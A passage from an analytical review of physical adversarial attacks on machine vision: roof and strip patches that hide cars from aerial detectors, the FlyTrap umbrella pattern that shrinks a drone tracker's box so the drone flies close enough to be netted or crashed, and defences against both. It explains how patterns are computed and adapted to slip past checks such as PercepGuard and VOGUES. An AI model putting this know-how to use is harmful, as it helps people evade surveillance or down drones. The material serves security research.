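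As one would expect, the duller patch was weaker against two of four detectors. But it was stronger against three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. The team tested whether the lower vividness or the smaller number of colours explained this and found that neither did. The particular colours in the palette mattered more, but the team could not establish why.

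### What altitude leaves of the pattern

A camera can't record detail finer than its pixels. Shrestha and colleagues express the loss as the number of patch texels (the small squares of colour that make up the pattern) that fall within the width of one image pixel:

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

Each image pixel spans $\rho = Rg/s$ texels in each direction, where $R$ is the number of texels across the patch, $s$ is the width of the patch in metres and $g$ is the width of ground that one pixel covers, also in metres. The patch had 256 texels across two metres, and each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so $\rho$ = 256 × 0.056 / 2.0 = 7.17. Each pixel therefore blends about 51 texels (7.17 squared) into one colour, and the patch is only about 36 pixels wide in the image.

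The camera of the earlier examples, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and pointing straight down, gives these values for the same patch:

| Altitude | Ground per pixel | Width of the patch in the image | Texels per image pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2 cm | 100 pixels | 2.6 |
| 60 m | 6 cm | 33 pixels | 7.7 |
| 100 m | 10 cm | 20 pixels | 12.8 |
| 400 m | 40 cm | 5 pixels | 51.2 |

At 400 metres the whole pattern covers only 25 pixels, or two or three if the detector shrinks the image to a third of its width and height. With so few pixels, no choice of colours can have much effect. At lower altitudes an attacker can use coarser shapes. Shrestha and colleagues blurred the pattern as a camera would while computing it, so that the program didn't optimise detail that would disappear. A larger patch would also help, but it has to fit on the roof.

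In their simulations, the effect faded quickly with altitude. They counted how often the patch made the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 miss a vehicle it had otherwise located. With the camera pointing almost straight down, this happened in 69% of cases between 19 and 30 metres, 18% between 30 and 40, 7% between 40 and 50, and 4% above 50. The rate also fell as the camera tilted away from vertical, from 29% within ten degrees to zero beyond 60 degrees. An ordinary decal of the same size had almost no effect at any altitude or angle, so the decline comes from the computed pattern. Each altitude band contained only 55 to 68 cases, but the fall is too steep to be chance.

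When a drone approaches from high up, the patch is therefore weakest when the drone first searches for vehicles and strongest when it is close. By then the drone may already have detected the car, and hiding it would require a different attack that misleads the tracker.

### On the roof or around the car

Woo and Lee compared putting the pattern on a car's roof, on three strips around the car, and on two strips along its sides. They pasted each version into photographs of a street taken from about 40 metres up, and did the same with random patterns of equal size. For each car, they measured how much the pattern lowered the detector's objectness score, as a share of the score without it. Without any pattern, the detector's average precision was 56.2%.

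| Layout | Objectness reduction, computed pattern | Objectness reduction, random pattern | Average precision, computed pattern | Average precision, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 72.6% | 29.1% | 6.0% | 20.0% |
| Three strips around the car | 85.5% | 20.7% | 7.5% | 27.3% |
| Two strips at the sides | 67.4% | 15.7% | 10.9% | 39.7% |

The strips around the car reduced objectness the most, by 85.51%. Detectors also learn from what usually surrounds a car, as the tests on AI-generated aerial scenes suggested, so they can miss a car even when nothing covers it. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, found from maps of the detectors' attention that the area around a target matters a great deal, and placed their patterns only there. They claim that the attack works in real scenes and transfers well between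 aerial detectors.

However, the random patterns also caused much of the fall in average precision. A random square on the roof lowered it from 56.2% to 20.0%, and the computed pattern lowered it by another 14 points, so about 72% of the total fall came from having any colourful square there. By this measure, the computed patterns caused most of the fall only for the two side strips, where the random pattern caused 37% of it, although Woo and Lee write that the computed patterns account for most of the loss.

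They report that the order is reversed outdoors, where the roof patch does best. They explain that a roof patch moves with the car and stays visible, while strips on the ground work only if the car stands in exactly the right place. The explanation is sensible, but all eleven values in their table of physical results are the same as those of Du and colleagues, whom the table cites, and the numbers of video frames match too. The two papers therefore report the same outdoor experiment.

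In that experiment, Du and colleagues divided a car's average objectness score with the patch by its average score without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. For a grey car parked in the sun, the ratio was 0.251 with the roof patch and 0.429 with the strips. For a white car, it was 0.285 with the roof patch and 0.748 with the strips. The roof patch was more effective on both cars, but a test of two parked cars in one street is too small to show that this holds generally.

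### Separating the pattern from the object

A square on a roof hides part of the car and changes its outline whatever is printed on it. To find out what the computation adds, researchers need a size-matched control, an ordinary object as large as the patch in the same place. Shrestha and colleagues used one for every attack they measured. They define the net effect as

$$net = ASR_{attack} - ASR_{control}$$

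where $ASR$, the attack success rate, is the share of vehicles a model located without the patch and lost with it. For detectors, locating a vehicle meant a box with a score of at least 0.5 and enough overlap with the true one. The control was an unoptimised cargo marking that had also served as the starting design for the patch.

They tested the patches in a simulated city, on 2,534 views of a box truck and two pickups from altitudes of 19 to 63 metres. The program had not used these views to compute the patches. They ran eleven models on the views: six segmentation models, four detectors, and one segmentation model that takes its target as a text prompt. They ran this last model with three different prompts, which makes thirteen test conditions. The program had full access to one segmentation model and to the detector RetinaNet. Every other result depended on whether the patches also worked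 on models the program had no access to.

The detectors hardly reacted. These are the results for the patch with the theoretical palette, which was the stronger one against detectors:

| Detector | Lost with the patch | Lost with the ordinary decal | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 5.3% | 3.4% | 0.019 |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.2% | 1.1% | 0.021 |
| FCOS | 6.8% | 4.9% | 0.019 |
| YOLOv8n | 6.3% | 3.7% | 0.026 |

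At its most effective, the pattern hid 26 more vehicles per thousand than an ordinary decal did (a net effect of 0.026). In the printer's real colours, the pattern made FCOS lose 5.3% of the vehicles, compared with 4.9% for the decal, so nearly all of the apparent success came from the presence of any object at all. Full access to RetinaNet made no visible difference, since it was no easier to fool than the detectors the program had never used. When the pattern succeeded, it usually pushed the detection score just below the threshold. In the examples shown, scores of 0.57 to 0.90 fell to between 0.42 and 0.49, so a detector with a threshold of 0.4 would still have detected those vehicles.

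Some segmentation models lost a far larger share of vehicles. The printable patch made DeepLabv3 lose 77% of the vehicles it had located, and the decal 17%. But DeepLabv3 performed poorly on these images even before the attack, locating only 678 of the 2,534 vehicles. SegFormer-B2, which located most of them, lost under 2%. The model with text prompts lost 56% with the prompt "a car", and 33% with the decal alone. One of its three prompts found no vehicles even before the attack, so the attack's effect could not be measured for that prompt.

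These small effects don't prove that detectors are safe. The patch had to stay close to a plausible cargo marking and use a limited set of colours, which weakened it. In one comparison, which used a smaller patch, the success rate against SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% without such limits to 0.1% with all of them. A poorly computed attack can also make a model look robust. One segmentation model seemed nearly immune, with a success rate of 0.5%, until the team found that the program computing the patch had failed to make progress. After a repair, the rate rose to 5.9%. The team reports no similar repair for the attacks on detectors.

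The team also tested how much less effective a patch is when a single "universal" pattern must work for all vehicles and views. They compared universal patches with patches computed separately for each of 24 views from above, again using SegFormer-B0 as the target. With free choice of colours, the single-view patches hid the vehicle from the model in all 24 cases and stopped it from detecting 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. The universal patch with free colours hid the vehicle in 58% of cases and stopped the model from detecting 6.5% of those pixels. For the printable universal patch, the figures were 42% and 3%.

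Single-view patches, which are fitted to one image, are useless in practice because the attacker would have to know the exact image the drone will take. They also explain why pictures of patch attacks can look so dramatic. If a published example shows a car vanishing well beyond the edges of the patch, the first thing to check is whether the researchers fitted the patch to that one picture.

Finally, the team printed the decal in miniature, stuck it on two die-cast model cars and photographed each pose with and without it. A model car photographed from proportionally closer covers as many pixels as a real one, so each photograph corresponded to a real altitude. In 21 pairs that altitude was within the simulated range, and the detector found the car in both photographs of each pair. The printed decal's true success rate is therefore below 13.3% with 95% confidence. The rate in simulation was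 12.1%, so the photographs gave no evidence that the attack works in print, but they could not rule out that it works as well as in simulation.

Even this bound overstates how much the test shows, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. The paper does not specify which model the 12.1% belongs to. If the rate for detectors is closer to the 3% to 7% found in simulation, 21 photographs were unlikely to show it. The decal did succeed once, in a photograph taken from closer than the simulated range, where the score fell from 0.57 to 0.36. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a 12.1% rate from zero would take about a hundred pairs. They also warn against applying their bound to full-size vehicles outdoors.

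### Two outdoor tests with opposite results

Du and colleagues tested patches on three full-size cars. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres, then compared 5,783 frames with patches to 1,568 without. On the street, the roof patches cut the average objectness score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value, whether the cars were in sun or shade, moving or parked. In the car park, the three cars' scores fell to 21%, 51% and 75% of normal.

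A detector can still find a car after its score drops. Most of these cars normally scored above 0.9. At a detection threshold of 0.5, a car that starts at 0.9 is still detected if its score falls to 75% of that, or about 0.67, but is narrowly missed at 51%, or 0.46. So one of the three cars in the car park would have stayed visible in the average frame, and another would have flickered in and out of detection.

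Hartnett and colleagues, most of them from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, tested printed patches at a property in the Mojave Desert. A drone followed a Jeep with a 1.2-metre patch on its roof and recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from about 120 metres up. The team also laid patches on the ground along the route. They ran the video through four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN, three of them trained on aerial images. No patch suppressed the box on the Jeep in any frame, or created the false boxes seen in digital tests. The team concluded that these attacks are no immediate threat to such systems, but granted that a different attack or a better-resourced team might succeed.

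| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | About 40 and 60 m | Mostly about 120 m, with some closer passes |
| Images used to compute the patch | Photographs of the same street and car park | Satellite, aircraft and drone images of other places |
| Goal of the computation | Lower the highest objectness score | Raise the detector's total error |
| Simulated views | Varied size, angle and light | Varied size, for one patch only |
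| Measure of success | Fall in the average score | Missing or extra boxes, judged by eye |

Distance alone can make a patch much less effective. With the camera of the earlier examples, a 1.2-metre patch is 30 pixels wide from 40 metres, 20 from 60 metres and 10 from 120 metres. These widths vary between real cameras, but the simulated success rates against SegFormer-B0 fell to 4% above 50 metres.

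The Mojave patches also had the wrong scale. Hartnett and colleagues computed one of them as a square 160 pixels wide on satellite images where each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground. That square would be 48 metres wide on the ground, about 40 times the width of the printed patch. The team found that shrinking a digital patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect completely, and they suspect scale was the main cause of the failure. Varying the size during the computation did not help, but they varied it only between half and double, far less than a factor of 40. Du and colleagues pasted their patches into the training images at roughly their real size.

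The two computations also had different goals. A program that raises a detector's total error can succeed by creating false boxes without removing the vehicle's own box. In digital tests, the smaller patch did this to one of Hartnett and colleagues' models, lowering its average precision from 0.71 to 0.14 but its average recall only from 0.77 to 0.74. The detector still found the vehicle, but with many false alarms. The team notes that such a patch makes no sense on a vehicle someone wants to hide, because it draws boxes to that spot. They put it on the Jeep because that made it easy to film against many backgrounds.

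Both teams had access to the model, so access alone doesn't explain why their results differed. They also knew different amounts about the place. Du and colleagues computed each patch from hundreds of photographs of the scene where they later used it, taken from the same height. Hartnett and colleagues used images of other places, and their detectors were also tested on unfamiliar terrain. An opponent in the field might obtain the model from a captured drone, but would still have to guess the next drone's altitude and viewing direction.

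Du and colleagues tested random patterns only digitally, so their successful outdoor tests had no control. In the car park images, random patterns lowered the objectness score by 51% on average, compared with 88% for the computed patch. Outdoors in the same car park, two of the three cars lost 49% and 25% of their score with the printed patch, so a random pattern might have done as much. The evidence for the computed pattern is better on the street, where random roof patterns lowered the score by 29% digitally and the printed patches lowered it by 66% to 80%. These measures are not quite the same, and testing a blank panel on the same three cars would have shown whether the pattern itself made the difference.

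The desert test, in which the patterns failed, had its own weaknesses. Hartnett and colleagues looked for boxes that appeared or vanished, so they could have missed a fall in score from 0.9 to 0.7. Their detectors were also poor. The one trained on satellite images had an average precision of 0.05 on its own test set, against a baseline of 0.22 for that dataset, and it labelled the Jeep a haul truck. They defend using such detectors on the grounds that many real users will also have lightly adapted models.

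Together, the two tests suggest that a patch can lower a detector's scores when its maker knows the model, the place and the distance, but that it fails easily when these change. A drone that varies its altitude and approach makes the attack harder. Hartnett and colleagues also argue that a patch is worth using only if it works better than ordinary camouflage or a sheet over the vehicle. Neither test included that comparison.

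### Making detectors harder to fool

Some defences look for the patch and paint over it before the detector runs. They need no change to the detector, but an attacker who knows about the defence can compute a pattern that it misses. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that smooth patterns with few colours are harder to find than the gaudy patterns developers usually use to test these defences, but they did not check this.

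Other researchers change the training of the detector itself. In adversarial training, engineers compute attacks while the network is learning and train it to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{P} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x, P), y)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta(x, P)$ is the output of a detector with adjustable values $\theta$ for image $x$ with patch $P$ in it, $y$ is the correct answer and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error. The inner part searches for the patch that causes the largest error, and the outer part adjusts the network to withstand it. Training takes much longer because each step includes an attack, and the detector usually gets worse on ordinary images. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), in its review of earlier work, reports an accuracy loss of up to 20% on clean images for the common form of adversarial training. For one method designed for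 detectors, average precision fell by 36%.

A detector hardened against patches finds fewer unpatched vehicles, even on flights where no one uses a patch. Suppose an ordinary detector finds 80% of vehicles without a patch and 20% of those with one, while a hardened detector finds 65% and 55%. If 30% of all vehicles carry patches, both detectors find 62% of vehicles. If patches are rarer than that, the hardened detector misses more vehicles overall.

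Wang and colleagues designed a method that needs less computation, for teams with fewer than a thousand labelled images. They first train the detector normally. Then they black out everything outside the labelled boxes and paste patches of random pixels on the vehicles, so that the network learns to recognise a car from the car itself, even when a patch covers part of it. Finally, they mix the original images back in, because a network trained only on blacked-out images could learn to label anything that isn't black as a car. The method doesn't require computing an attack, and it adds no computation in flight because it changes only the training.

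They tested the resulting detector against roof patches, including ones computed with full knowledge of the defence. Its confidence on clean images stayed above 0.90, and under attack it was up to 0.32 higher than with the best existing defences. They report that the gains held with printed patches. However, confidence does not measure the share of cars found. The main experiments also used a fixed camera above a street, so the distance to the cars varied much less than it would for a drone.

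Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the result. One way to get this proof is to cover one part of the image after another and run the detector on each version. If the patch is small enough, at least one version hides it completely. The guarantee holds only under the proof's assumptions. Wang and colleagues note that ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for detectors, fails when there are several patches or a large one. Small cars in aerial images are also difficult to protect this way, because a cover large enough to hide the patch may hide the car too.

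Another certified method, randomised smoothing, adds noise to many copies of an image and combines the model's answers. It needs thousands of runs per frame, according to Wang and colleagues. Its proof covers slight changes spread over the whole image, so it does not apply to patches. Scaleout's demonstration drone takes 30 milliseconds to process an image, so a thousand runs would take 30 seconds, in which the drone would travel 600 metres.

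Tests of a defence, like tests of an attack, need a control in which an ordinary object the same size as the printed pattern covers the same part of the vehicle's roof. Shrestha and colleagues point out that without this control, a defence gets full credit for resisting the pattern, even though part of the effect it overcame came from covering the roof.

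## Misleading the tracker that steers the drone

A pattern that hides a car from a detector has to work in every frame, because each new image gives the detector another chance to find the car. An attack on a tracker that steers a drone can make later errors more likely, because the drone moves in response to a wrong box and then takes the next picture from the wrong place.

Suppose a drone is following a person 12 metres away, and the tracker's box is half its proper size for a single frame. The distance control moves the drone forward. At 30 frames a second and a speed of 5 metres a second, the drone covers about 17 centimetres before the next frame arrives. If the box in that frame is correct, the person looks slightly too large and the drone backs off, so one bad frame does almost no harm. If the box stays too small for a second, the drone can come five metres closer, and it won't back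 off until the error ends.

A tracker that steers a drone works in a closed loop, because its output changes its next input. Tests on recorded video are open-loop, since the camera follows the same path whatever the tracker does. They can show that a bounding box is wrong, but not where the drone would end up.

### Pulling the drone in

Xie and colleagues, whose FlyTrap study appeared at a security conference in February 2026, report that researchers had attacked trackers for years before anyone tried to control a drone's distance this way. Many earlier attacks changed the pixels of a recorded video, which a person standing in a field can't do. Others used physical objects. Wiyatno and Xu displayed patterns on a television screen in 2019, Ding and colleagues printed them on letter-size paper in 2021, and Muller and colleagues projected them with light in 2022. A screen is awkward to carry,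 a sheet that small is barely visible from the air, and a projector needs suitable light and a flat surface nearby. None of the systems these teams attacked used the box to control distance.

Some earlier attacks made the tracker lose its target, which interrupts the drone, but its operator can select the person again. FlyTrap keeps the tracker locked on while its box covers the wrong thing. The person being followed opens an umbrella with a computed pattern and points it at the drone. The tracker's box shrinks to part of the pattern, and because the drone is designed to keep the box the same size, it flies closer. Xie and colleagues explain in their conference slides that this rule is partly meant to keep the drone from hitting the person.

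The distance control ignores boxes with low scores, so the program that computes the pattern tries to raise the box's score as well as shrink the box. The program otherwise resembles those that compute patterns for car roofs.

When the box shrinks, the tracker also searches a smaller area in the next image, because it sets the search area by the size of the last box. Once the box covers only a piece of the umbrella, that area may no longer contain the whole person. In one test video, a second person walked close past the umbrella, and the tracker's box stayed on the pattern. Xie and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrow search and partly to the pattern's high score.

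### How close the drone comes

The pinhole camera from the first section predicts where the drone will stop. Let $s_h$ be the height of the person, $s_u$ the width of the umbrella and $d_0$ the starting distance. At the start the person fills $f s_h / d_0$ pixels, and this is the size that the distance control tries to maintain. Now the tracker draws its box around a part of the umbrella, and $r$ is the length of that part as a share of the umbrella's width. At distance $d$ the box is $f r s_u / d$ pixels long. The drone stops approaching when the two sizes are equal:

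$$\frac{f\, r\, s_u}{d} = \frac{f\, s_h}{d_0}$$

The focal length cancels, which leaves

$$d = \lambda\, r\, d_0, \qquad \lambda = \frac{s_u}{s_h}$$

An umbrella 1.08 metres wide and a person 1.8 metres tall give $\lambda$ = 0.6. If the box covers half the umbrella's width, $r$ = 0.5, and a drone that started at 12 metres stops at 0.6 × 0.5 × 12 = 3.6 metres. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the person was 150 pixels tall in the image at 12 metres. The piece of umbrella in the box is 0.54 metres wide, which is 45 pixels at 12 metres and 150 pixels at 3.6 metres.

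Both $\lambda$ and $r$ are ratios of lengths here. Xie and colleagues define their shrink rate as the area of the box divided by the visible area of the umbrella, but their proof uses it as a ratio of lengths. A box with half the umbrella's area has about 0.71 of its width, so the drone in the example would stop at 5.1 metres instead of 3.6. The paper's remark that a shrink rate of 0.5 halves the distance is correct only for lengths, and only if the umbrella is as large as the person. The mismatch doesn't affect the physical tests, in which the team measured distances directly.

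The same formula gives the box an attacker needs for each result, again from 12 metres and with $\lambda$ = 0.6:

| Final distance | Largest box, as a share of the umbrella's width | As a share of its area |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 m | 100% | 100% |
| 6 m | 83% | 69% |
| 3.6 m | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 m | 7% | 0.5% |

Moving the tracker's box from the person to the whole umbrella would be enough to bring the drone to 7.2 metres. Bringing it within arm's reach is much harder, because the tracker must lock on to a spot about 7.5 centimetres wide and give it a high score.

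The final distance is also proportional to the starting distance. Xie and colleagues say consumer drones can usually follow people from up to about 20 metres, and mention a police model with a zoom camera that can read licence plates from about 250 metres. With the same half-width box, a drone that follows someone from 250 metres would stop 75 metres away, far beyond the reach of a net.

### A pattern for every distance

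With a simple pattern on the umbrella, the tracker locks on to one fixed area, such as a shape in the middle. As the drone approaches, this area fills more of the image until the tracker's box returns to its original size, and the drone stops. To pull the drone closer, the pattern must make the box cover a smaller and smaller part of the umbrella as the camera approaches.

Xie and colleagues achieved this by simulating the drone's approach while computing the pattern. Their program rendered the umbrella in three dimensions, pasted it into video frames and enlarged the scene step by step, as if the drone were flying closer. At each step it calculated the largest box that would still draw the drone to the next distance. The resulting pattern contains smaller and smaller structures, some of which a camera can resolve only from close up. When the team filmed printed umbrellas from several distances,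 the tracked share fell as the camera came closer. It hardly changed for patterns computed without the simulated approach.

The team first measured success on recorded video of four people in places such as grass fields and car parks. A frame counted as a success if the box was small enough, had a high enough score and lay entirely within the umbrella. They averaged the share of successful frames over a range of size and score limits. This measure is strict, since a pattern that always shrank the box to half the umbrella's area would get only about 50%.

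The comparison was an umbrella with a photograph of the person whom the drone was following. Such an umbrella requires no knowledge of the tracker at all. These are the averages over four trackers, the recent MixFormer and three versions of an older design called SiamRPN:

| Print on the umbrella | Familiar person and place | New place | New person | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the person | 36.0% | 27.3% | 15.0% | 12.6% |
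| Pattern computed with a simulated approach | 53.6% | 61.8% | 56.6% | 34.0% |

The computed pattern did better in new places than in the familiar one, which suggests that the test videos weren't equally difficult. Comparing the two prints within a column is therefore safer. For a familiar person in a familiar place, the photograph did slightly better than the patterns computed without a simulated approach, which averaged 33.9%. Its main weakness is that it works poorly for anyone else.

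Simulating the approach made the patterns less likely to work on trackers other than the one they were computed for. On those trackers, they succeeded in 4.0% of cases on average, compared with 13.1% for patterns computed without the simulation. The pattern that transferred best was computed for MixFormer without the simulation and succeeded in 18.2% of cases. It looks roughly like a standing person, which may be why other trackers also respond to it.

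### Tests with a known tracker

For their white-box tests, Xie and colleagues built a drone that ran the four trackers on board. An experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella, rather than flying it, until the tracker's box was as large as it had been at the start, the point at which the distance control would have stopped the drone. They did this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, with six patterns.

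The team counted three outcomes, each based on the drone's distance. At 9 metres, a net launcher can reach the drone. At 6 metres, an attacker can mislead its stereo cameras with projected light, an attack on the sensors themselves. At half a metre, the person can hit the drone with the umbrella, which the team counts as a crash.

All attempts ended within 9 metres, and all but one within 6. These two results are weaker than they look, because if the starting distances were a metre apart, four of the seven were already within 9 metres before anyone opened an umbrella. The half-metre criterion is more informative. Both patterns computed with a simulated approach met it in all seven attempts, and the four patterns computed without one never did. This difference is large enough to leave little doubt that the simulated approach brings the drone that close.

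Carrying the drone by hand is a good way to measure where the box size balances, but it leaves out wind, momentum and the usual view from above. A flying drone might overshoot the balance point and hit the person, or tilt so sharply that the pattern leaves the picture. The team also used the same person and place as in the training videos. The 100% success rate therefore comes from a test without flight, in which the attacker had the exact model and knew the scene.

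### Flights with commercial drones

In the black-box tests, Xie and colleagues flew three consumer drones ten times each, without access to the drones' software. An observer walked beside the flight path and estimated the distance from markers on the ground.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m (crash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
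| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 80% |

Ten flights are too few to estimate the true rates precisely. The rows also aren't comparable, because the Mini 4 Pro would have had to travel more than 11 metres to count as a crash, while the other two had only about 1.5 metres to go because their factory-set following distance is that short.

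A recording of the Mini 4 Pro controller's screen confirms the mechanism, showing DJI's tracking box on a small part of the umbrella while the drone flies forward at 5 metres a second and descends at 2.5. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones crash because they lack a check on the tracker's state that DJI's more advanced models have, and so chase the shrunken target at high speed. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) adds that the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors. Its camera is therefore the only instrument that could detect that it is about to hit someone.

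Of the printed patterns, only the human-shaped one computed for MixFormer without a simulated approach worked on the commercial drones. The patterns that brought the carried drone within half a metre every time did not work on them. The table therefore shows results for the best of several umbrellas, and an attacker who had to pick one pattern in advance should expect worse results.

The team also tested an ordinary black umbrella in the same set-up, and none of the commercial drones reacted to it in ten tests. Another computed pattern with a similar distribution of colours also failed to pull the drones in. These tests make it unlikely that covering the person or showing bright colours was enough to attract them.

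The experiments don't show whether the pattern had to be computed. The successful umbrella shows something like a small standing person, and in the video tests against MixFormer, a photograph of the person scored 46.3%, while patterns computed without a simulated approach scored 42.0%. A printed photograph might therefore have fooled the commercial drones as well. Xie and colleagues report no flights with one, though that would have been the most useful comparison. If a photograph worked, the weakness would be easier to exploit than the paper suggests, because an attacker wouldn't need a model of the tracker.

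Press accounts sometimes go further than these results. DroneXL reports that all three drones came close enough for capture or a crash, but the Mini 4 Pro did so in six of ten flights. Bell (2026) writes in the university's announcement, *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones*, that the attack can work in a variety of weather and lighting conditions, but the paper gives no success rates by weather. Bell also points out that the people with a motive for the attack range from criminals evading a police drone to victims of stalkers who use drones.

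The results provide little evidence about terminal guidance, since an attack drone doesn't try to keep its distance, and pulling one closer would put the person in more danger. FlyTrap also keeps the tracker's box within the umbrella, so a drone aiming at the centre of the box would still hit the umbrella or the person behind it.

### Checking the box against other evidence

A tracker's own score does not protect against this attack, because the pattern raises it. Self-driving vehicle researchers have developed checks that compare a model's output with other evidence, and Xie and colleagues tested three of them. For two, they also computed new patterns designed to pass the check, which requires the attacker to know both the tracker and the check.

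PercepGuard checks the box's shape and how it changes between frames. A pedestrian's box is usually tall and narrow, and it changes differently from a car's. A small network predicts the type of object from the last ten boxes, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if the prediction isn't a pedestrian. To evade this check, the adapted pattern produces a box with human proportions.

VOGUES brings in two more models. One is an ordinary detector, whose box must overlap the tracker's by at least 0.5. The other locates the joints of the body, and a further network judges whether their movement over time looks human. The adapted pattern has to fool the detector and imitate a human pose as well as mislead the tracker. The figures are the shares of cases in which each check raised an alarm, averaged over four trackers:

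| Check | Person without an umbrella | Ordinary umbrella | FlyTrap | FlyTrap adapted to the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | Not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard caught most of the original attacks but almost none of the adapted ones. If its 0.7% false alarm rate is per frame, a drone that processes 30 frames a second would get a false alarm about every five seconds. Its designer would have to program it to wait for several alarms in a row before acting.

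The results for VOGUES are harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues regard the adapted attack as a success because, for three of the four trackers, it set off fewer alarms than an ordinary umbrella did. This shows that the check, as they ran it, can't distinguish the attack from someone sheltering from the rain. But the attack still set off the alarm about half the time. A drone that stopped approaching at every alarm might well resist the attack, but it would also stop following many people who had opened an ordinary umbrella. That could be acceptable for a camera drone, but it would give anyone with an umbrella an easy way to escape a police drone.

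The team had to rebuild the network that VOGUES uses to judge poses, because its developers had not released it. They also adapted the check to a tracker that follows one object, whereas the original handles several objects. They may therefore have underestimated the original system, whose developers claimed a detection rate of 98.4%.

VisionGuard monitors the vehicle's movement rather than the image. It predicts the vehicle's speed from its recent motion and raises an alarm when the real speed differs too much. This works against attacks on detectors because they often succeed in one frame and fail in the next, which makes the vehicle jerk. A tracker's box changes smoothly, however, and a drone that FlyTrap is pulling in moves much like one following a person who is walking away. In simulation, VisionGuard raised no alarm during the attack at any setting, even those that caused a false alarm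 during normal tracking. The team tested only one attack and one normal flight, each in a straight line for about 13 seconds. The explanation is still convincing, because the attack changes where the drone goes without making its movement abnormal.

Requiring the patterns to pass a check weakened the attack only slightly. Against MixFormer, the attack's score on recorded video fell from 78.7% to 76.8% for patterns that also had to pass PercepGuard, and to 69.4% for those that had to pass VOGUES. Against one version of SiamRPN, the score rose. But all the tests of these checks used recorded video or simulation. The team hasn't shown a printed umbrella that both evades a check and pulls in a flying drone, and the one pattern that worked on commercial drones wasn't designed to evade checks.

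### Other defences and the manufacturers' replies

PercepGuard and VOGUES both rely on what the camera sees, and the attacker controls a large part of that. DroneXL suggests comparing the tracker's output with satellite navigation, motion sensors or a depth sensor before the drone acts on it. Simple geometry could provide another comparison. A drone that hovers 6 metres above flat ground and looks down at a person at 30 degrees is 6 / sin 30° = 12 metres away. If the tracker's box around the person shrinks by half, the person should be 24 metres away, and the angle should have fallen to about 14 degrees. If the angle is still 30 degrees, the person is still 12 metres away and the box is wrong. The calculation would be wrong on hilly ground, and a drone flying at head height couldn't use it. Neither DroneXL nor Xie and colleagues tested a check of this kind.

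Hardening the tracker itself is also difficult. Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training or certified defence designed for trackers that follow a single object, since most of that work concerns models that assign labels. An earlier method by Jia and colleagues does protect such trackers by cleaning each frame before use, but it was meant for small changes spread over the pixels rather than printed patterns. It also needs repeated calculations for every frame, and if these slow the tracker, the target moves further between frames and is easier to lose.

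Xie and colleagues told DJI and HoverAir about the weakness before they published. DJI confirmed to Military.com that it had received the findings, but declined to comment on the uses described because its products "are not intended for military purposes" (*What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, 2026). That doesn't answer the main point, since the flights tested a function that DJI sells to consumers for filming themselves. The article contains no reply from HoverAir. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, HoverAir promises to publish weaknesses on its website, where appropriate, once it has repaired them, and lists security support for its X1 models until the end of 2030.

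## Decoys, disguise and camouflage against machine vision

The builders of a plywood howitzer do not need a program to compute a pattern against a particular model, as they would for a car roof or an umbrella. They only have to guess which features a detector uses to recognise a howitzer and put them on a worthless object. People can also hide such features on a real object, by hanging branches on a tank, or present a form that the training pictures lack, as when a soldier rolls towards a camera instead of walking.

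Armies used decoys, disguise and camouflage long before machine vision, so a decoy that draws a missile may have fooled a person rather than software. Records of most of the famous cases include good photographs and a plausible account of the purpose, but no measurement of the effect on software.

### Tyres on bombers

On 28 August 2023 a satellite photographed a Tu-95 bomber at Russia's Engels-2 air base with car tyres on its wings and the top of its fuselage. Pictures of other aircraft under tyres followed. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) explains the tyres as a way to confuse missiles that carry an infrared camera and compare its view with stored pictures of the target as they approach. Ukraine had received Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles with such seekers, and tyres would change the camera's view of the aircraft.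 Some observers took the tyres for cheap armour, as Ukrainian long-range drones had attacked the base many times.

The article treats a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation. Moore said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Her remark is about software and doesn't show what Russian commanders intended. She didn't name a model or give an error rate. The effect is plausible, because a detector looking straight down relies mostly on the outline of the wings and fuselage, which tyres break up. It could be tested with just pictures of the same bomber with and without tyres, but no such test appears to be public.

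Ukraine's drone strikes on four Russian air bases in June 2025 don't settle the question either. United24 Media's *Inside Ukraine's AI Drone Strike* reports that Ukraine had trained the recognition software on bombers at a museum in Poltava. But Ukrinform's *SBU releases unique footage of Operation Spiderweb* quotes the Ukrainian security service as saying that the operation combined software with manual control, and that some drones switched to the software when they lost their signal. A pilot, rather than the software, could therefore have guided the drone in any given hit on a bomber.

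Moore was more concerned about how long it takes to respond. If retraining a model to recognise bombers with tyres takes six months, the opponent can put something else on the wings the next day. She wanted users to be able to label new pictures and retrain the model themselves.

### Painted aircraft

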